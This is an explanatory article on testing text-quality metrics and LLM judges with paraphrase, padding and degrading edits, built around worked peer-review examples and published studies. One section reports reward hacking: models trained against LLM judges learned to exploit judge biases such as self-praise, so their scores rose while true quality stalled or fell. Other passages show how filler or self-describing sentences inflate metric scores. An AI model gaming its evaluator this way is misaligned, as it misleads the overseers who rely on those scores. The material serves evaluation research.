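# Testing automatic text-quality metrics with paraphrase and padding

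## What do text-quality metrics measure, and why test them by editing the text?

An automatic text-quality metric gives a text a numerical score without a human rater. Researchers use metrics to compare translation systems, summarizers and chatbots, and developers increasingly train these systems to score well on them. Metrics stand in for human judgement, which *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the gold standard but too slow and expensive at large scale. One way to test a metric is to edit a text without changing its content, score it again, and see whether the score changes.

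Suppose a reviewer of a scientific paper writes:

> The paper uses only one dataset. The proof assumes independent noise, but the sensor data are correlated.

A paraphrase changes the wording or sentence structure and keeps the content:

> The authors work with a single dataset. Their proof treats the noise as independent, although the sensor readings are correlated.

Padding adds words that carry no new information about the paper:

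> The paper uses only one dataset. The proof assumes independent noise, but the sensor data are correlated. Peer review is an important part of science, and every paper deserves careful attention.

The score each version deserves depends on the construct, a term from psychological testing for the quality a measure is meant to capture. If the construct is informativeness, all three versions deserve the same score because they make the same two criticisms. If it includes concision, the padded version deserves a slightly lower score. Few constructs seem to justify a higher score for the extra sentence, though politeness might.

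### How the main kinds of metric compute a score

The oldest metrics still in wide use count the words that a candidate (the text being scored) shares with a reference (another text on the same task). *ROUGE* (2004), a package for scoring summaries, counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words), word sequences and word pairs that a machine-written summary shares with human-written ones. BLEU, a machine-translation metric, calculates the fraction of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of candidates that are too short.

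Suppose a second reviewer of the same paper wrote: "One dataset is not enough. The noise in the sensor data is correlated, but the proof assumes independent noise." This review can serve as the reference, which need not be perfect. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary peer reviews as references. Recall is the share of the reference's 19 words that the candidate matches, and precision is the share of the candidate's words that find a match. Counting single words gives the following.

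| Version | Words | Matches | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 13 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase | 20 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Padded | 31 | 14 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

The paraphrase's score shift (score after the edit minus score before) is −0.21 for recall, because "single" does not match "one" and "readings" does not match "data". Padding lowers precision and raises recall, but recall rises only because the filler happens to contain the word "is".

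*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaced exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a contextual embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. BERTScore pairs each candidate token with the most similar reference token and averages the similarities, so "single" and "one" now count as a near match. It still needs a reference and comes in precision and recall versions.

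Another family scores a text by how probable it is. The general form in *BARTScore* (2021), with every token weighted equally, is

$$\text{score}(x \to y) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where a language model called BART supplies the probability of each token of text *y*, given text *x* and the tokens of *y* so far. What the number means depends on which texts go in. With the source document as *x* and the candidate as *y*, the score is about faithfulness and needs no reference. With the reference as *x* it is a kind of precision, and with the candidate as *x* and the reference as *y* a kind of recall. Perplexity, a simpler relative, leaves *x* out and measures how predictable the candidate is on its own.

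An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text or choose between two texts, usually against written criteria. The score or choice is the metric. Some prompts also include a reference. LLM judges are now the usual choice for open-ended tasks where word counts and fixed answers are inadequate.

A reward model is a language model with its output layer changed to produce a single number. It is trained on pairs of outputs, A and B, where people preferred A. Standard training increases σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the model's score and σ converts the difference into a probability. Neither training nor scoring requires a reference text. Any feature, including length, that distinguishes the preferred outputs from the others in the training data can affect the score.

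### How researchers usually validate a metric, and what they can miss

Researchers usually test all these metrics by measuring how well they agree with people. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) list the forms this test takes for LLM judges: correlation with human ratings, correlation between rankings of systems, and agreement with human preferences or labels. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares how people and the metric order the same texts and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

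Here are five invented reviews with human ratings, and, as the metric, a bare word count.

| Review | Human rating | Rank | Word count | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 150 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 120 | 2 |
| D | 7 | 4 | 240 | 4 |
| E | 9 | 5 | 310 | 5 |

With no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a text's two ranks and n is the number of texts. Only B and C differ, by one place each, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. That would be very high for a real metric. The four LLM judges that Xu and colleagues tested in 2026 reached between 0.40 and 0.48 on news summaries, and between 0.46 and 0.54 on one set of peer-grading reports, where BLEU scored −0.33. Yet adding 200 words of filler to review A would lift it from last place to second in the metric's ranking. The correlation doesn't show this weakness because the good reviews in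 this sample were also the long ones.

*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) computed a range of quality measures on reviews from scientific venues and found that all of them, including review length, correlated positively with one another. Long reviews often do contain more, so some of the correlation between word count and the other measures reflects real content. This makes it harder to notice when a metric is rewarding length itself.

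Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, give the extreme example of a test set that holds only professionally written replies and ungrammatical nonsense, on which a grammar checker would look like an excellent judge of dialogue. They define a spurious correlate as a feature that tracks human ratings on the evaluation data but not on a carefully constructed test set. They then looked for spurious correlates in published metrics. DAE, a model trained to detect whether a summary is faithful to its article, had a correlation of 0.38 with human ratings and 0.76 with "density", the average length of the passages a summary copies from the article. Density alone matched the human ratings about as well as DAE did.

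The same dependence appeared in rankings of 16 summarization systems. Density put 81% of system pairs in the right order, and DAE put 80%. Among the systems that are faithful without much copying, which included the best ones of the time, the figures dropped to 40% and 38%, below the 50% expected by chance.

A metric can correlate highly with human judgments and still have a bias large enough to reorder a leaderboard. AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often an LLM judge prefers their answers to a baseline's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that this ranking was strongly sensitive to answer length, yet already had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. Correcting for length raised the correlation only to 0.98, but it changed the order of the models.

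Aggregate agreement also doesn't show where the errors fall. Cong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to ratings of 1,600 summaries by 17 small open-weight judges and by human raters, allowing for how strict each rater was. The two groups' estimates of summary quality correlated at ρ = 0.37. Cong and colleagues also measured how far the ratings for each summary and criterion scattered around the model's prediction, as a sign of how hard that case was to judge. The two groups' estimates of difficulty correlated at 0.09. Restricting the comparison to expert raters and the larger judges raised the correlation for quality to 0.69 but did not change the correlation for difficulty.

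One way to deal with length is to control for it statistically. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, did this for 45 solutions that people had graded blind. BLEU correlated with the grades at 0.70 (Pearson), and controlling for length weakened the correlation without removing it. This is some evidence that BLEU was measuring more than length, though the graders worked from the same reference solution as BLEU, so some correlation was to be expected anyway. Statistical control also covers only the features someone thought to measure. Editing a text allows a comparison between two versions of it. The paper under review, the reviewer's criticisms and the reference all stay the same, so a consistent score shift across many texts must come from the edit. Durmus and colleagues could say only that DAE may rely on copying, but changing only how much a text copies and watching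 the score would test this.

### When the score becomes a target

A metric that favors longer text does limited harm unless people write to score well on it, and leaderboards give developers a reason to do so. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, proprietary models generally moved up after the length correction because their answers were shorter. This fits the suspicion that developers of open models had been exploiting the benchmark's bias toward long answers.

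Training changes it more. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a metric scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring kind more likely. For open-ended text the metric is often an LLM judge working through a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the resulting score as a fixed proxy for quality, and recalls the classic finding that hard optimization against an imperfect proxy ends in reward hacking: the score goes up without the improvement it should stand for. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as

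$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

that is, true quality plus the judge's biases plus noise. Reward hacking is the case where training raises B while r_true stalls or falls.

Since nobody can observe r_true directly, the researchers introduced a known bias by adding 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an output showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They kept the score without the bonus as a record of quality. In six of eight settings, the small model they trained learned to trigger the bonus, and the rewarded score kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or dropped. On a benchmark of health questions, training with the plain judge raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

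The bias in that experiment was artificial, so the result shows what training does with a flaw, but not how large the natural flaws are. *RLAR* (2026) offers a hint about the natural flaw for length. It found that models trained against a GPT-5 judge consistently wrote outputs 30% longer than models trained partly on rule-based rewards, though length alone can't show whether the extra text was filler.

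Xu and colleagues call a metric statistically aligned if its scores correlate with human ratings on ordinary texts, and strategically aligned if it resists edits that seek a higher score without adding task-relevant information. In practice, they require the score to drop when an edit removes or corrupts content, and not to rise when an edit only changes presentation, as rephrasing and filler do. The terms come from economic work on how to pay people for honest reports. A training run searches for outputs that score well, so it affects a weak metric much as a strategic person would, even though it has no strategy in the human sense. A metric can be statistically aligned without being strategically aligned. In the 2026 experiments, the LLM judges had the best correlations with human ratings, but manipulations still raised their scores in 18 to 26 of 30 tests.

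### From stress tests to paraphrase and padding

Researchers were editing texts to test metrics before they used LLMs as judges. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) supplied 34 edit templates for six tasks, with each template aimed at one criterion. For example, removing stop words (such as "the" and "of") hurts fluency, so a fluency metric should give the edited text a lower score.

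He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, applied the idea in a broad set of stress tests. They took human-written texts as candidates, damaged them in a controlled way, and failed any metric that did not score the damaged set lower. MAUVE, a metric that compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones, fell only from 0.961 to 0.949 when ten random tokens replaced the opening of each text, but fell to 0.005 when they replaced the end. BERTScore's combined precision-and-recall score did not fall when they cut off the ends of news summaries, because precision rose with each cut and offset the loss in recall.

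UniEval, which asks a language model yes-or-no questions about a summary, failed more severely. When He et al. replaced each summary with a sentence describing the summary as coherent, consistent and relevant, the average overall score rose from 0.864 to 0.905. ROUGE-L, which counts shared word sequences, fell from 0.286 to 0.126 with the same replacement.

They present these tests as a complement to correlation with human ratings. Neither method can replace the other, since BLEU passed all of their stress tests for translation even though newer metrics correlate better with human ratings.

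A stress test of this kind checks whether the score falls when the text gets worse, while paraphrase and padding test whether the score stays the same when the content does. Xu and colleagues used both kinds of test in their 2024 work on scoring peer reviews without a gold-standard answer. Alongside deletions and other degradations (edits that remove or corrupt content), they had language models rephrase the reviews and appended the same sentences, which carried no information, to every one. The degradations serve as controls, since a metric that gave every text a 5 would be perfectly stable under paraphrase and padding.

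## When does an edit leave a text's content and quality unchanged?

A score shift counts against a metric only if the edit changed nothing that the metric should reward. An edit labeled a paraphrase or filler can still change something that matters, because it may preserve some properties of a text and not others. An edit preserves meaning if both versions make the same claims, task information if the edited version tells the reader nothing new about the subject, and quality if both versions serve the reader equally well.

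These can come apart. "Peer review is an important part of science" is a new claim, so adding it to a review changes what the text says, but it brings no information about the paper under review. A grammatical repair can keep both the claims and the information, and still improve the text. Suppose a reviewer writes:

> Only one dataset the paper is using, and proof it assume the noise independent but data of sensors they have correlation.

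An editor turns this into:

> The paper uses only one dataset. The proof assumes independent noise, but the sensor data are correlated.

Both versions make the same two criticisms, so they deserve the same score for informativeness. The edited version deserves a higher score for helpfulness because the paper's authors would have to read the first one twice.

What an edit has to preserve therefore depends on the construct being measured, and keeping the meaning is sometimes not enough. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of sorting passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer.

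### What the edits in published tests change

When Xu and colleagues had language models rephrase peer reviews in 2024, their prompt told the models to keep the review's structure and content, but also to correct the grammar, fix awkward phrasing and make the language "more natural and native-sounding".

A fair judge could score a review somewhat higher after an edit that makes it easier to follow. The LLM judge in the study scored reviews from 0 to 10 for understanding the paper, covering its major aspects, backing up criticisms with specifics and making constructive suggestions. Grammar isn't one of these criteria, so on a strict reading, correcting it shouldn't change the score. But the judge also had to assess how well the review gave the authors valuable feedback, and feedback they can't follow has little value. Legitimate increases should therefore be concentrated in badly written reviews.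 A similar increase for reviews that were already fluent would be much harder to justify.

The "meaningless elongation" in the same study includes some meaningful content. Xu and colleagues put a fixed introduction at the start of each of the four sections in the conference's review form. The introduction to the section on strengths and weaknesses had two gaps, which GPT-4o filled with short summaries of the strengths and weaknesses named in the review. These summaries might help an author who is skimming a rambling review, so a judge who cares about helpfulness could fairly give them a little credit. They may also add information unintentionally, since the prompt required two strengths and two weaknesses from every review, including any that mentioned only one.

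The fixed sentences deserve no credit, and some may deserve a penalty. In one, the reviewer promises to assess whether the experiments can be reproduced, even if the review never does so. Promises like this resemble the judge's own criteria, so they are a good way to detect a judge that accepts a review's description of itself without checking it. Leaving out the two generated summaries would give a cleaner test of padding.

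In their 2026 tests, Xu and colleagues used a looser rephrasing prompt that let the model reorganize the review but not add facts or change the reviewer's stance. One of their own metrics gave higher scores to reviews rephrased this way, which it had not done with the 2024 version, so they suspect that the new order made reviews easier to match with the reference.

Reorganizing a text seems to deserve credit more often than improving its grammar does. Suppose a reviewer lists remarks on a paper in page order, and a flaw in the proof comes seventh, after a complaint about font size. Moving that remark to the top shows the authors what to fix first. It may also change the review's meaning, because readers tend to take the first criticism as the most serious, and the reviewer may not have seen it that way.

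*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a software library for testing LLM judges, has a verbosity test in which a language model writes a shorter and a longer version of a response. The longer version should contain "additional explanation" but the same factual content, which is hard to achieve because an explanation usually adds content. A review that explains why correlated noise undermines the proof is better than one that only mentions the correlation, and a fair judge should rate it higher.

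Whether an edit leaves a text's quality unchanged depends on what the benchmark measures. On HarmBench, one of the four benchmarks in the study, the judge labels whether a response violates a safety policy, and a wordier version of a harmful response is still harmful. PERSUADE consists of school essays, which the judge grades from 1 to 6, and a longer version that explains its argument better deserves a better grade. Even the paraphrase test is doubtful on PERSUADE, because it changes an essay's wording and sentence structure, and the benchmark is meant to assess writing quality. Dev and colleagues expected the grade to stay the same. They attribute the judges' weaker results on the essays to the six-point scale, but the judges may also have responded to real changes in the writing.

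### Hedging and strengthening a claim

Researchers often test paraphrase alongside edits that change how strongly a text makes its claims. In the 2026 tests by Xu and colleagues, hedging turned "the method is effective" into "the method may have some merit", and strengthening turned "a reasonable approach" into "a groundbreaking contribution". Xu and colleagues describe hedging as leaving the topical content unchanged, which is true, but the hedged sentence makes a different claim.

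Changing how strongly a reviewer makes a claim changes the claim. If "the method is effective" becomes "the method may have some merit", a claim that a careful experiment could refute becomes one that hardly anything could refute, and an editor deciding whether to accept the paper learns much less from it. Replacing "reasonable" with "groundbreaking" also changes the meaning, not just the emphasis, since many reasonable approaches break no new ground.

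These edits are still useful in a test like Xu and colleagues', which only requires that the score not rise, because a vaguer or more boastful review normally shouldn't score higher. Hedging does sometimes improve a review, though. If a reviewer writes "the proof is wrong" after failing to follow one step, "the proof may be wrong" is the better review. Hedging is less suited to a test that expects the score to stay the same, because a sound metric should usually score the hedged version lower.

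Totals from the 2026 paper need careful reading because only 14 of its 30 manipulation tests used rephrasing or filler. The other 16 changed the text's stance or the strength of its claims.

### Supposedly harmless edits that change the meaning

The general objection predates LLM judges and was first raised about translation systems. Researchers would make a small change to a sentence, translate both versions and count a very different translation as a failure of the system. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) objected that these researchers had largely ignored whether the change altered the sentence's meaning. Without that check, "he's very adversarial" counts as a harmless variant of "he's very friendly", and a system that translates both correctly appears to have failed.

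They proposed measuring the damage on both sides. Let *s* be the similarity in meaning between the original and the edited input, from 0 to 1. Let *d* be the fraction by which the edit lowers the translation's similarity to a reference translation. The edit counts as a successful attack if

$$s + d > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad d > 1 - s,$$

which means that the translation has lost more of its meaning than the input has. The same reasoning applies to metrics. A fall in score is evidence against a metric only to the extent that it exceeds the fall in quality.

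Michel and colleagues also tried to make edits that were more likely to preserve meaning. One method replaced a word only with one of its ten nearest neighbors in the translation model's embedding space, and another only scrambled the letters inside a word. Nearest-neighbor replacement could still change the meaning. In one French example, "Why do this?" became "interrogate do this?". On chrF, a 100-point measure of shared character sequences, French sentences averaged 87 against the originals after scrambling, 78 after nearest-neighbor replacement, and 74 after unrestricted substitution.

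Scrambling letters is a suitable test for translation systems, which should handle typos, but not for quality metrics. Typos make a text worse, so a lower score is not an error.

Follow-up work mostly confirmed the criticism. Morris and colleagues examined two programs designed to fool text classifiers by swapping words for synonyms. Earlier surveys had often asked human raters how similar two texts were, but people may call two texts similar because only one word differs, even if that word reverses the meaning. Morris and colleagues instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. The two programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70. One of them had changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

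Tightening one program's filters for meaning and grammar cut its success rate at fooling classifiers from over 80% to under 20%. Stricter filters also reject some good edits, so the removal of bad edits can't explain the whole drop. The drop still suggests that much of the classifiers' apparent fragility came from edits that had changed the text's meaning or broken its grammar.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the problem to the choice of synonyms. They studied a program that took synonyms from WordNet, a database of word senses, without checking which sense the sentence used. For example, "recommend" shares one sense with "commend" and another with "urge", but "urge" has the wrong sense for a sentence in which a critic highly recommends a film. Of 26,600 words that the program replaced, 20.2% received a synonym in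 the right sense and 75.4% received one in a wrong sense. Software assigned the senses, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

These older programs searched for any substitution that would change a classifier's answer. Changing the meaning is an easy way to do that, so they tended to damage the text. A language model asked only to paraphrase doesn't search for such substitutions, and is unlikely to confuse "recommend" with "urge". With a prompt like the ones above, it is more likely to improve the text, which also changes the text's quality.

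Another reply to the criticism was to make the edit as small as possible. *Pulling Out All The Full Stops* (Jwalapuram, 2023) added or removed a single punctuation mark at the end of a sentence and compared the result with the original. Adding a full stop to English sentences that had none lowered BLEU by 9.1 points from a perfect 100, but chrF by only 0.4, even though the words were unchanged.

But a single punctuation mark can change a text's meaning. Adding a question mark to "Iran releases British tanker" casts doubt on the event it reports. The score from COMET, a translation metric trained on human ratings, dropped by 6.8 points for an added full stop and by 18.2 for an added question mark. Jwalapuram counts both drops as oversensitivity, but a larger penalty for the question mark seems right.

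### One sentence, five edits

The table gives five edits, ordered from safe to unsafe, of a sentence from the invented review: "The proof assumes independent noise, but the sensor data are correlated." For each edit, it shows how many of the original's 11 words remain and whether the original and the edit imply each other.

| Edit | Edited sentence | Words kept | Original implies edit | Edit implies original |
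|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restructured | The proof assumes that the noise is independent, but the sensor data are correlated. | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Reworded | The proof treats the noise as independent, although the sensor readings are correlated. | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Explained | The proof assumes independent noise, but the sensor data are correlated, so the error bound is too optimistic. | 11 | No | Yes |
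| Hedged | The proof seems to assume independent noise, but the sensor data may be correlated. | 9 | Yes | No |
| Swapped | The proof assumes correlated noise, but the sensor data are independent. | 11 | No | No |

Restructuring changes only the grammar. Rewording is slightly riskier because "readings" is a little narrower than "data" and "although" puts a little less weight on the correlation. Still, few authors would respond differently to the two versions.

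The explained version keeps every claim and adds a consequence. An expert might have worked out the consequence alone, but the reviewer hadn't stated it, so a fair judge should reward the addition. The hedged version adds nothing and commits the reviewer to less, because "the data are correlated" implies "the data may be correlated" but not the reverse.

Word overlap is nearly useless for telling a safe edit from a damaging one. Swapping two words reverses the criticism but keeps every word of the original sentence, while the reworded sentence, a good paraphrase, keeps the fewest.

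### How to verify an edit

The most direct check is to ask people, without telling them how the text was edited. Merkhofer, Mendoza and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Models of Machine-Edited Text*, collected 14,400 such judgments on sentences from scientific abstracts and social media. In one task, judges saw an original and two edited versions and chose the version that better preserved the meaning. In the other, they saw only two edited versions and chose the one that read more as if a machine had altered it.

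A program that replaces letters with look-alikes, such as "1" for "l", won 79% of its comparisons for meaning on scientific abstracts, but judges practically never found its sentences more natural than the untouched originals. Meaning and quality therefore need separate questions. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) uses one question about whether the edited text is clear on its own and another about whether it preserves the original's meaning. Tests of paraphrase and padding need a third question, about whether either version includes anything about the subject that the other leaves out.

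Human comparison has several weaknesses. Choosing between two edits shows which is better but not whether either is good enough, so a fixed threshold like the one Morris and colleagues used is helpful. People also overlook small changes. Merkhofer and colleagues point out that swapping two digits in a scientific measurement can destroy its meaning without anyone noticing. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which meaningless text swayed human evaluations too, so blind quality ratings of padded text may share the bias that the check is supposed to find.

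Dev and colleagues used ten texts from each of three benchmarks, partly to keep the manual review manageable. Reviewers could accept, revise or reject each edit, and on those three benchmarks they accepted the edits unchanged, including the doubtful essay paraphrases. But in one set of altered transcripts of AI agents at work, they had to revise 14 of 16.

A stricter test of whether two texts have the same meaning is whether each entails the other. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. In the table, the explained version fails in one direction and the hedged version fails in the other, so a test in only one direction would pass one of them.

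Padding always fails the strict test, which requires the original and edited texts to entail each other, because the original doesn't entail the added sentences. For example, a review of a paper doesn't entail that peer review is important to science. For padded texts, it makes more sense to check that the edited version still entails the original, and then whether the added sentences contain any information about the subject. Entailment also doesn't measure grammar, order or tone, so an edit can pass in both directions and still greatly improve the text. The entailment judgment usually comes from a language model, which can be wrong, especially on long texts.

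A longer text is easier to check as a list of atomic claims, which are statements too small to split further. The checker breaks the original and the edited version into claims, matches the two lists and looks for anything missing or new. Xu and colleagues split references into claims for some of their metrics. They find that a language model tends to reason more reliably about single facts than about long passages, but note that splitting a text loses information.

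Splitting the example sentence into "the proof assumes independent noise" and "the sensor data are correlated" leaves two neutral statements and loses the criticism expressed by "but". A list of claims also drops the order and emphasis of the original, so it would not show the reorganization in the 2026 prompt. If a language model makes the lists, it may split the same content differently in the two versions and create false mismatches.

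A short program can find some errors without a language model by extracting every number, name and negation from both versions and flagging any difference. It will catch swapped digits that a tired reader misses. It will also raise false alarms, such as when "not independent" becomes "correlated", and it will miss any change that leaves the numbers, names and negations alone. It would pass the swapped sentence in the table, which contains none of these.

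The program should also flag edits that changed nothing. In the 2026 experiments, Xu and colleagues' software used the original text when a model failed to produce an edit. An unchanged text passes every test of whether meaning was preserved, and including it moves the average score change toward zero.

Automatic similarity scores are a weak substitute for all of this. In the human ratings that Michel and colleagues collected, BLEU, chrF and a third translation metric correlated with people's judgments of sameness at only 0.36 to 0.59. Chiang and Lee found that filters based on embedding similarity let through substitutions that changed the meaning. A more basic problem is that BLEU and chrF are themselves text-quality metrics, so a researcher who uses them to approve an edit relies on the kind of tool that the edit is meant to test.

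Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, describe the circularity of using a similarity model to check edits. If the model classifies an edit as preserving meaning but the metric's score changes, either the metric or the similarity model is faulty, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

The same problem arises when one language model checks another's paraphrase. In the experiments by Dev and colleagues, GPT-4o mini wrote the edits for three benchmarks and Gemini 3 Pro checked them. When Gemini returned a safety error, GPT-4o mini checked and approved its own edits instead. The judges being tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which belong to the same two model families. If related models miss the same errors, both the checker and the judge can miss a bad edit, and the judge is then wrongly counted as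 stable.

Huang and Baldwin tried two solutions. One was to measure the harm an edit does instead of assuming it does none. They altered machine translations, had people rate the originals and the altered versions, and compared the fall in the human ratings with the fall in the metric's score. In 25 of 36 combinations of metric, dataset and editing method, the metric's score fell significantly more than the human ratings. This method works even when an edit does some damage, but it requires human raters again.

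The other way was to use the metric to check itself. BERTScore can compare any two texts, so they looked for edited translations that it scored as nearly identical to the original translation but clearly further from the reference than the original was. Those two results conflict whatever the edit did to the meaning, so nobody has to verify the edit. Such cases were rare, at most 5.8% of sentences for any editing method and dataset. But the method can't detect a metric that is consistently wrong. A metric that ignored word order would treat the swapped sentence as identical to the original in both comparisons, and would pass.

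## How is the check set up and run?

The check compares each text's score before and after an edit, over enough texts for the average to mean something. The same steps work for any metric:

1. State the construct, and write down for each edit whether the score should rise, fall or stay the same.
2. Collect texts that range from poor to excellent, with the source documents or references that the metric needs.
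3. Write the edits: paraphrases, padding and degradations.
4. Verify the edits, and repair or drop any that fail.
5. Score each text before and after every edit, changing nothing else.
6. Compare the score shifts from paraphrase and padding with those from the degradations, and with how much the score varies when nothing changes.

The predictions should be made before the test is run, because someone who has seen the results can find a reason for almost any of them. For example, if padding lowers the score, they can say that the metric was always meant to measure concision.

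The texts should vary in quality, partly because scores have a maximum. A judge that gives a review 10 out of 10 can't score the padded version higher, so excellent texts can hide a bias toward padding. If the texts have human grades, the simplest approach is to take equal numbers from each grade. In a side experiment on restaurant reviews, Xu and colleagues kept only reviews of at least 1,000 characters, to get texts of reasonable quality. This probably made the data cleaner, but it also removed the short reviews that padding might have helped most.

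### A worked example from peer review

The 2024 study by Xu and colleagues sets out its workflow as an algorithm. It takes a metric *f*, an edit *M*, and *n* tasks with their texts:

1. For each task *i*, take the task *wᵢ*, a candidate *xᵢ* and a reference *yᵢ*.
2. Compute the original score, *sᵢ* = *f*(*wᵢ*, *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*).
3. Apply *M* to the candidate to get *xᵢ′*.
4. Compute the new score, *sᵢ′* = *f*(*wᵢ*, *xᵢ′*, *yᵢ*).
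5. After the last task, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the original scores, and μ′ and σ′ of the new ones.

The result is the standardized mean difference (SMD), which puts metrics with different scales on a common one:

$$d = \frac{\mu' - \mu}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2)/2}}.$$

The tasks were 300 randomly chosen papers submitted to ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. For each paper, the researchers drew three human reviews at random and used one as the candidate and two as references. Peer review suits this design because several people assess the same paper independently, so the references already exist. These reviews were also written before ChatGPT's release, so an LLM paraphrase replaced human prose with machine prose. If LLMs had written most of the reviews, the same edit might hardly have changed the style.

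The researchers ran the algorithm with six edits: two paraphrases, one kind of padding and three degradations. Their 2026 study extended the workflow to seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions, with about 200 candidates per test in the larger ones. They didn't use every edit on every dataset. The summaries, for example, received only two of the six.

### Choosing the paraphrasers

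A check with an LLM judge needs at least two paraphrasing models, from different families, because some judges favor their own family's writing. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to outputs from their own families, after controlling for quality, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding which model had written an answer did little to reduce a similar preference. The preference may come from shared style. Since a paraphrase puts a text into the paraphraser's style, a GPT judge might give a GPT paraphrase a higher score because of its style.

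In 2024, Xu and colleagues gave the same prompt to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and used GPT-4o as the judge. With only one judge, though, a larger rise for GPT-4o's paraphrases has two possible explanations: the judge prefers its own style, or GPT-4o writes better paraphrases. Research on family preference often meets this mixture of bias and quality, as the review of earlier work in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) shows. A second judge helps to separate them. Here are invented average score shifts on a ten-point scale:

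| Judge | GPT paraphrases | Claude paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Claude | +0.3 | +0.4 |

The GPT judge favors GPT paraphrases by 0.3, and the Claude judge disfavors them by 0.1. The difference, 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, measures family preference. If GPT simply wrote better paraphrases, both judges should favor them by a similar amount and the difference would be close to zero.

It also helps to have each model write two or three paraphrases of every text. Scoring one paraphrase many times shows how noisy the judge is, but not how much the score depends on its wording.

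### Choosing the filler

Fixed filler adds the same sentences to every text. A person can check it once for information about the task, and anyone who repeats the test can reuse it. The result may depend on the filler's wording, so using several fillers is safer than using one.

Generated filler fits each text and looks more like the padding a real writer would produce, but it can easily add content. For example, *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, used a prompt for solutions at least two to three times longer, with instructions to "add more explanation, detail each step thoroughly, and include additional context". Generated filler therefore needs checking in each text, and makes more sense as a second condition than as the only one.

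The position of the filler can matter too. Xu and colleagues put their filler at the start of each section of the review in 2024 and appended it in 2026. MAUVE scores change very differently when random words are added at the start of texts than at the end, so testing only one position can be badly misleading. A thorough check tests the same filler at the start, at the end and throughout the text.

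The amount of filler, or dose, should vary as well. The table shows why, by adding up to three sentences of filler to the invented review from the start and matching single words as before:

- "Peer review is an important part of science, and every paper deserves careful attention."
- "Reviewing is not easy, and there is rarely enough time in a busy season to do it well."
- "Thank you to everyone who takes part in the process."

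| Filler sentences | Words | Matches | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 13 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 31 | 14 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 49 | 18 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 59 | 18 | 0.95 | 0.31 |

A test with one sentence of padding would find a rise in recall of 0.05. With two sentences the rise is 0.26, because the second shares "is", "not", "enough" and "in" with the reference. The third adds nothing, since only one word of the reference is still unmatched. An LLM judge's scores could follow a different pattern, for example rising with a little filler and falling once the padding becomes obvious, so a test with only one amount of padding might land on either side of the peak.

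Padding adds both length and particular phrases, and either may change a metric's score. Scoring a shortened version with the same content helps to separate the two effects. For example, the invented review could begin "Only one dataset" instead of "The paper uses only one dataset". If longer texts get higher scores, the shortened version should score lower than the original and the padded version higher. If the padded version's score rises but the shortened version's doesn't fall, the increase is more likely to come from something in the filler, such as a promise to give constructive feedback.

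### Edits that should lower the score

Degradations expose a metric that gives every text a 5, which would pass every paraphrase and padding test. They also expose one that assigns random scores, which would pass those tests on average.

*Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of ways to reduce bias in LLM judges, builds this control into its verbosity test. It has 50 pairs of an answer and a longer version that is mostly filler, and 25 pairs of a full answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The two sets together separate three kinds of judge:

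| What the judge responds to | Original or padded? | Full or cut? |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | Prefers padded | Prefers full |
| Quality | Calls a tie or prefers original | Prefers full |
| Neither | No preference | Chooses at random |

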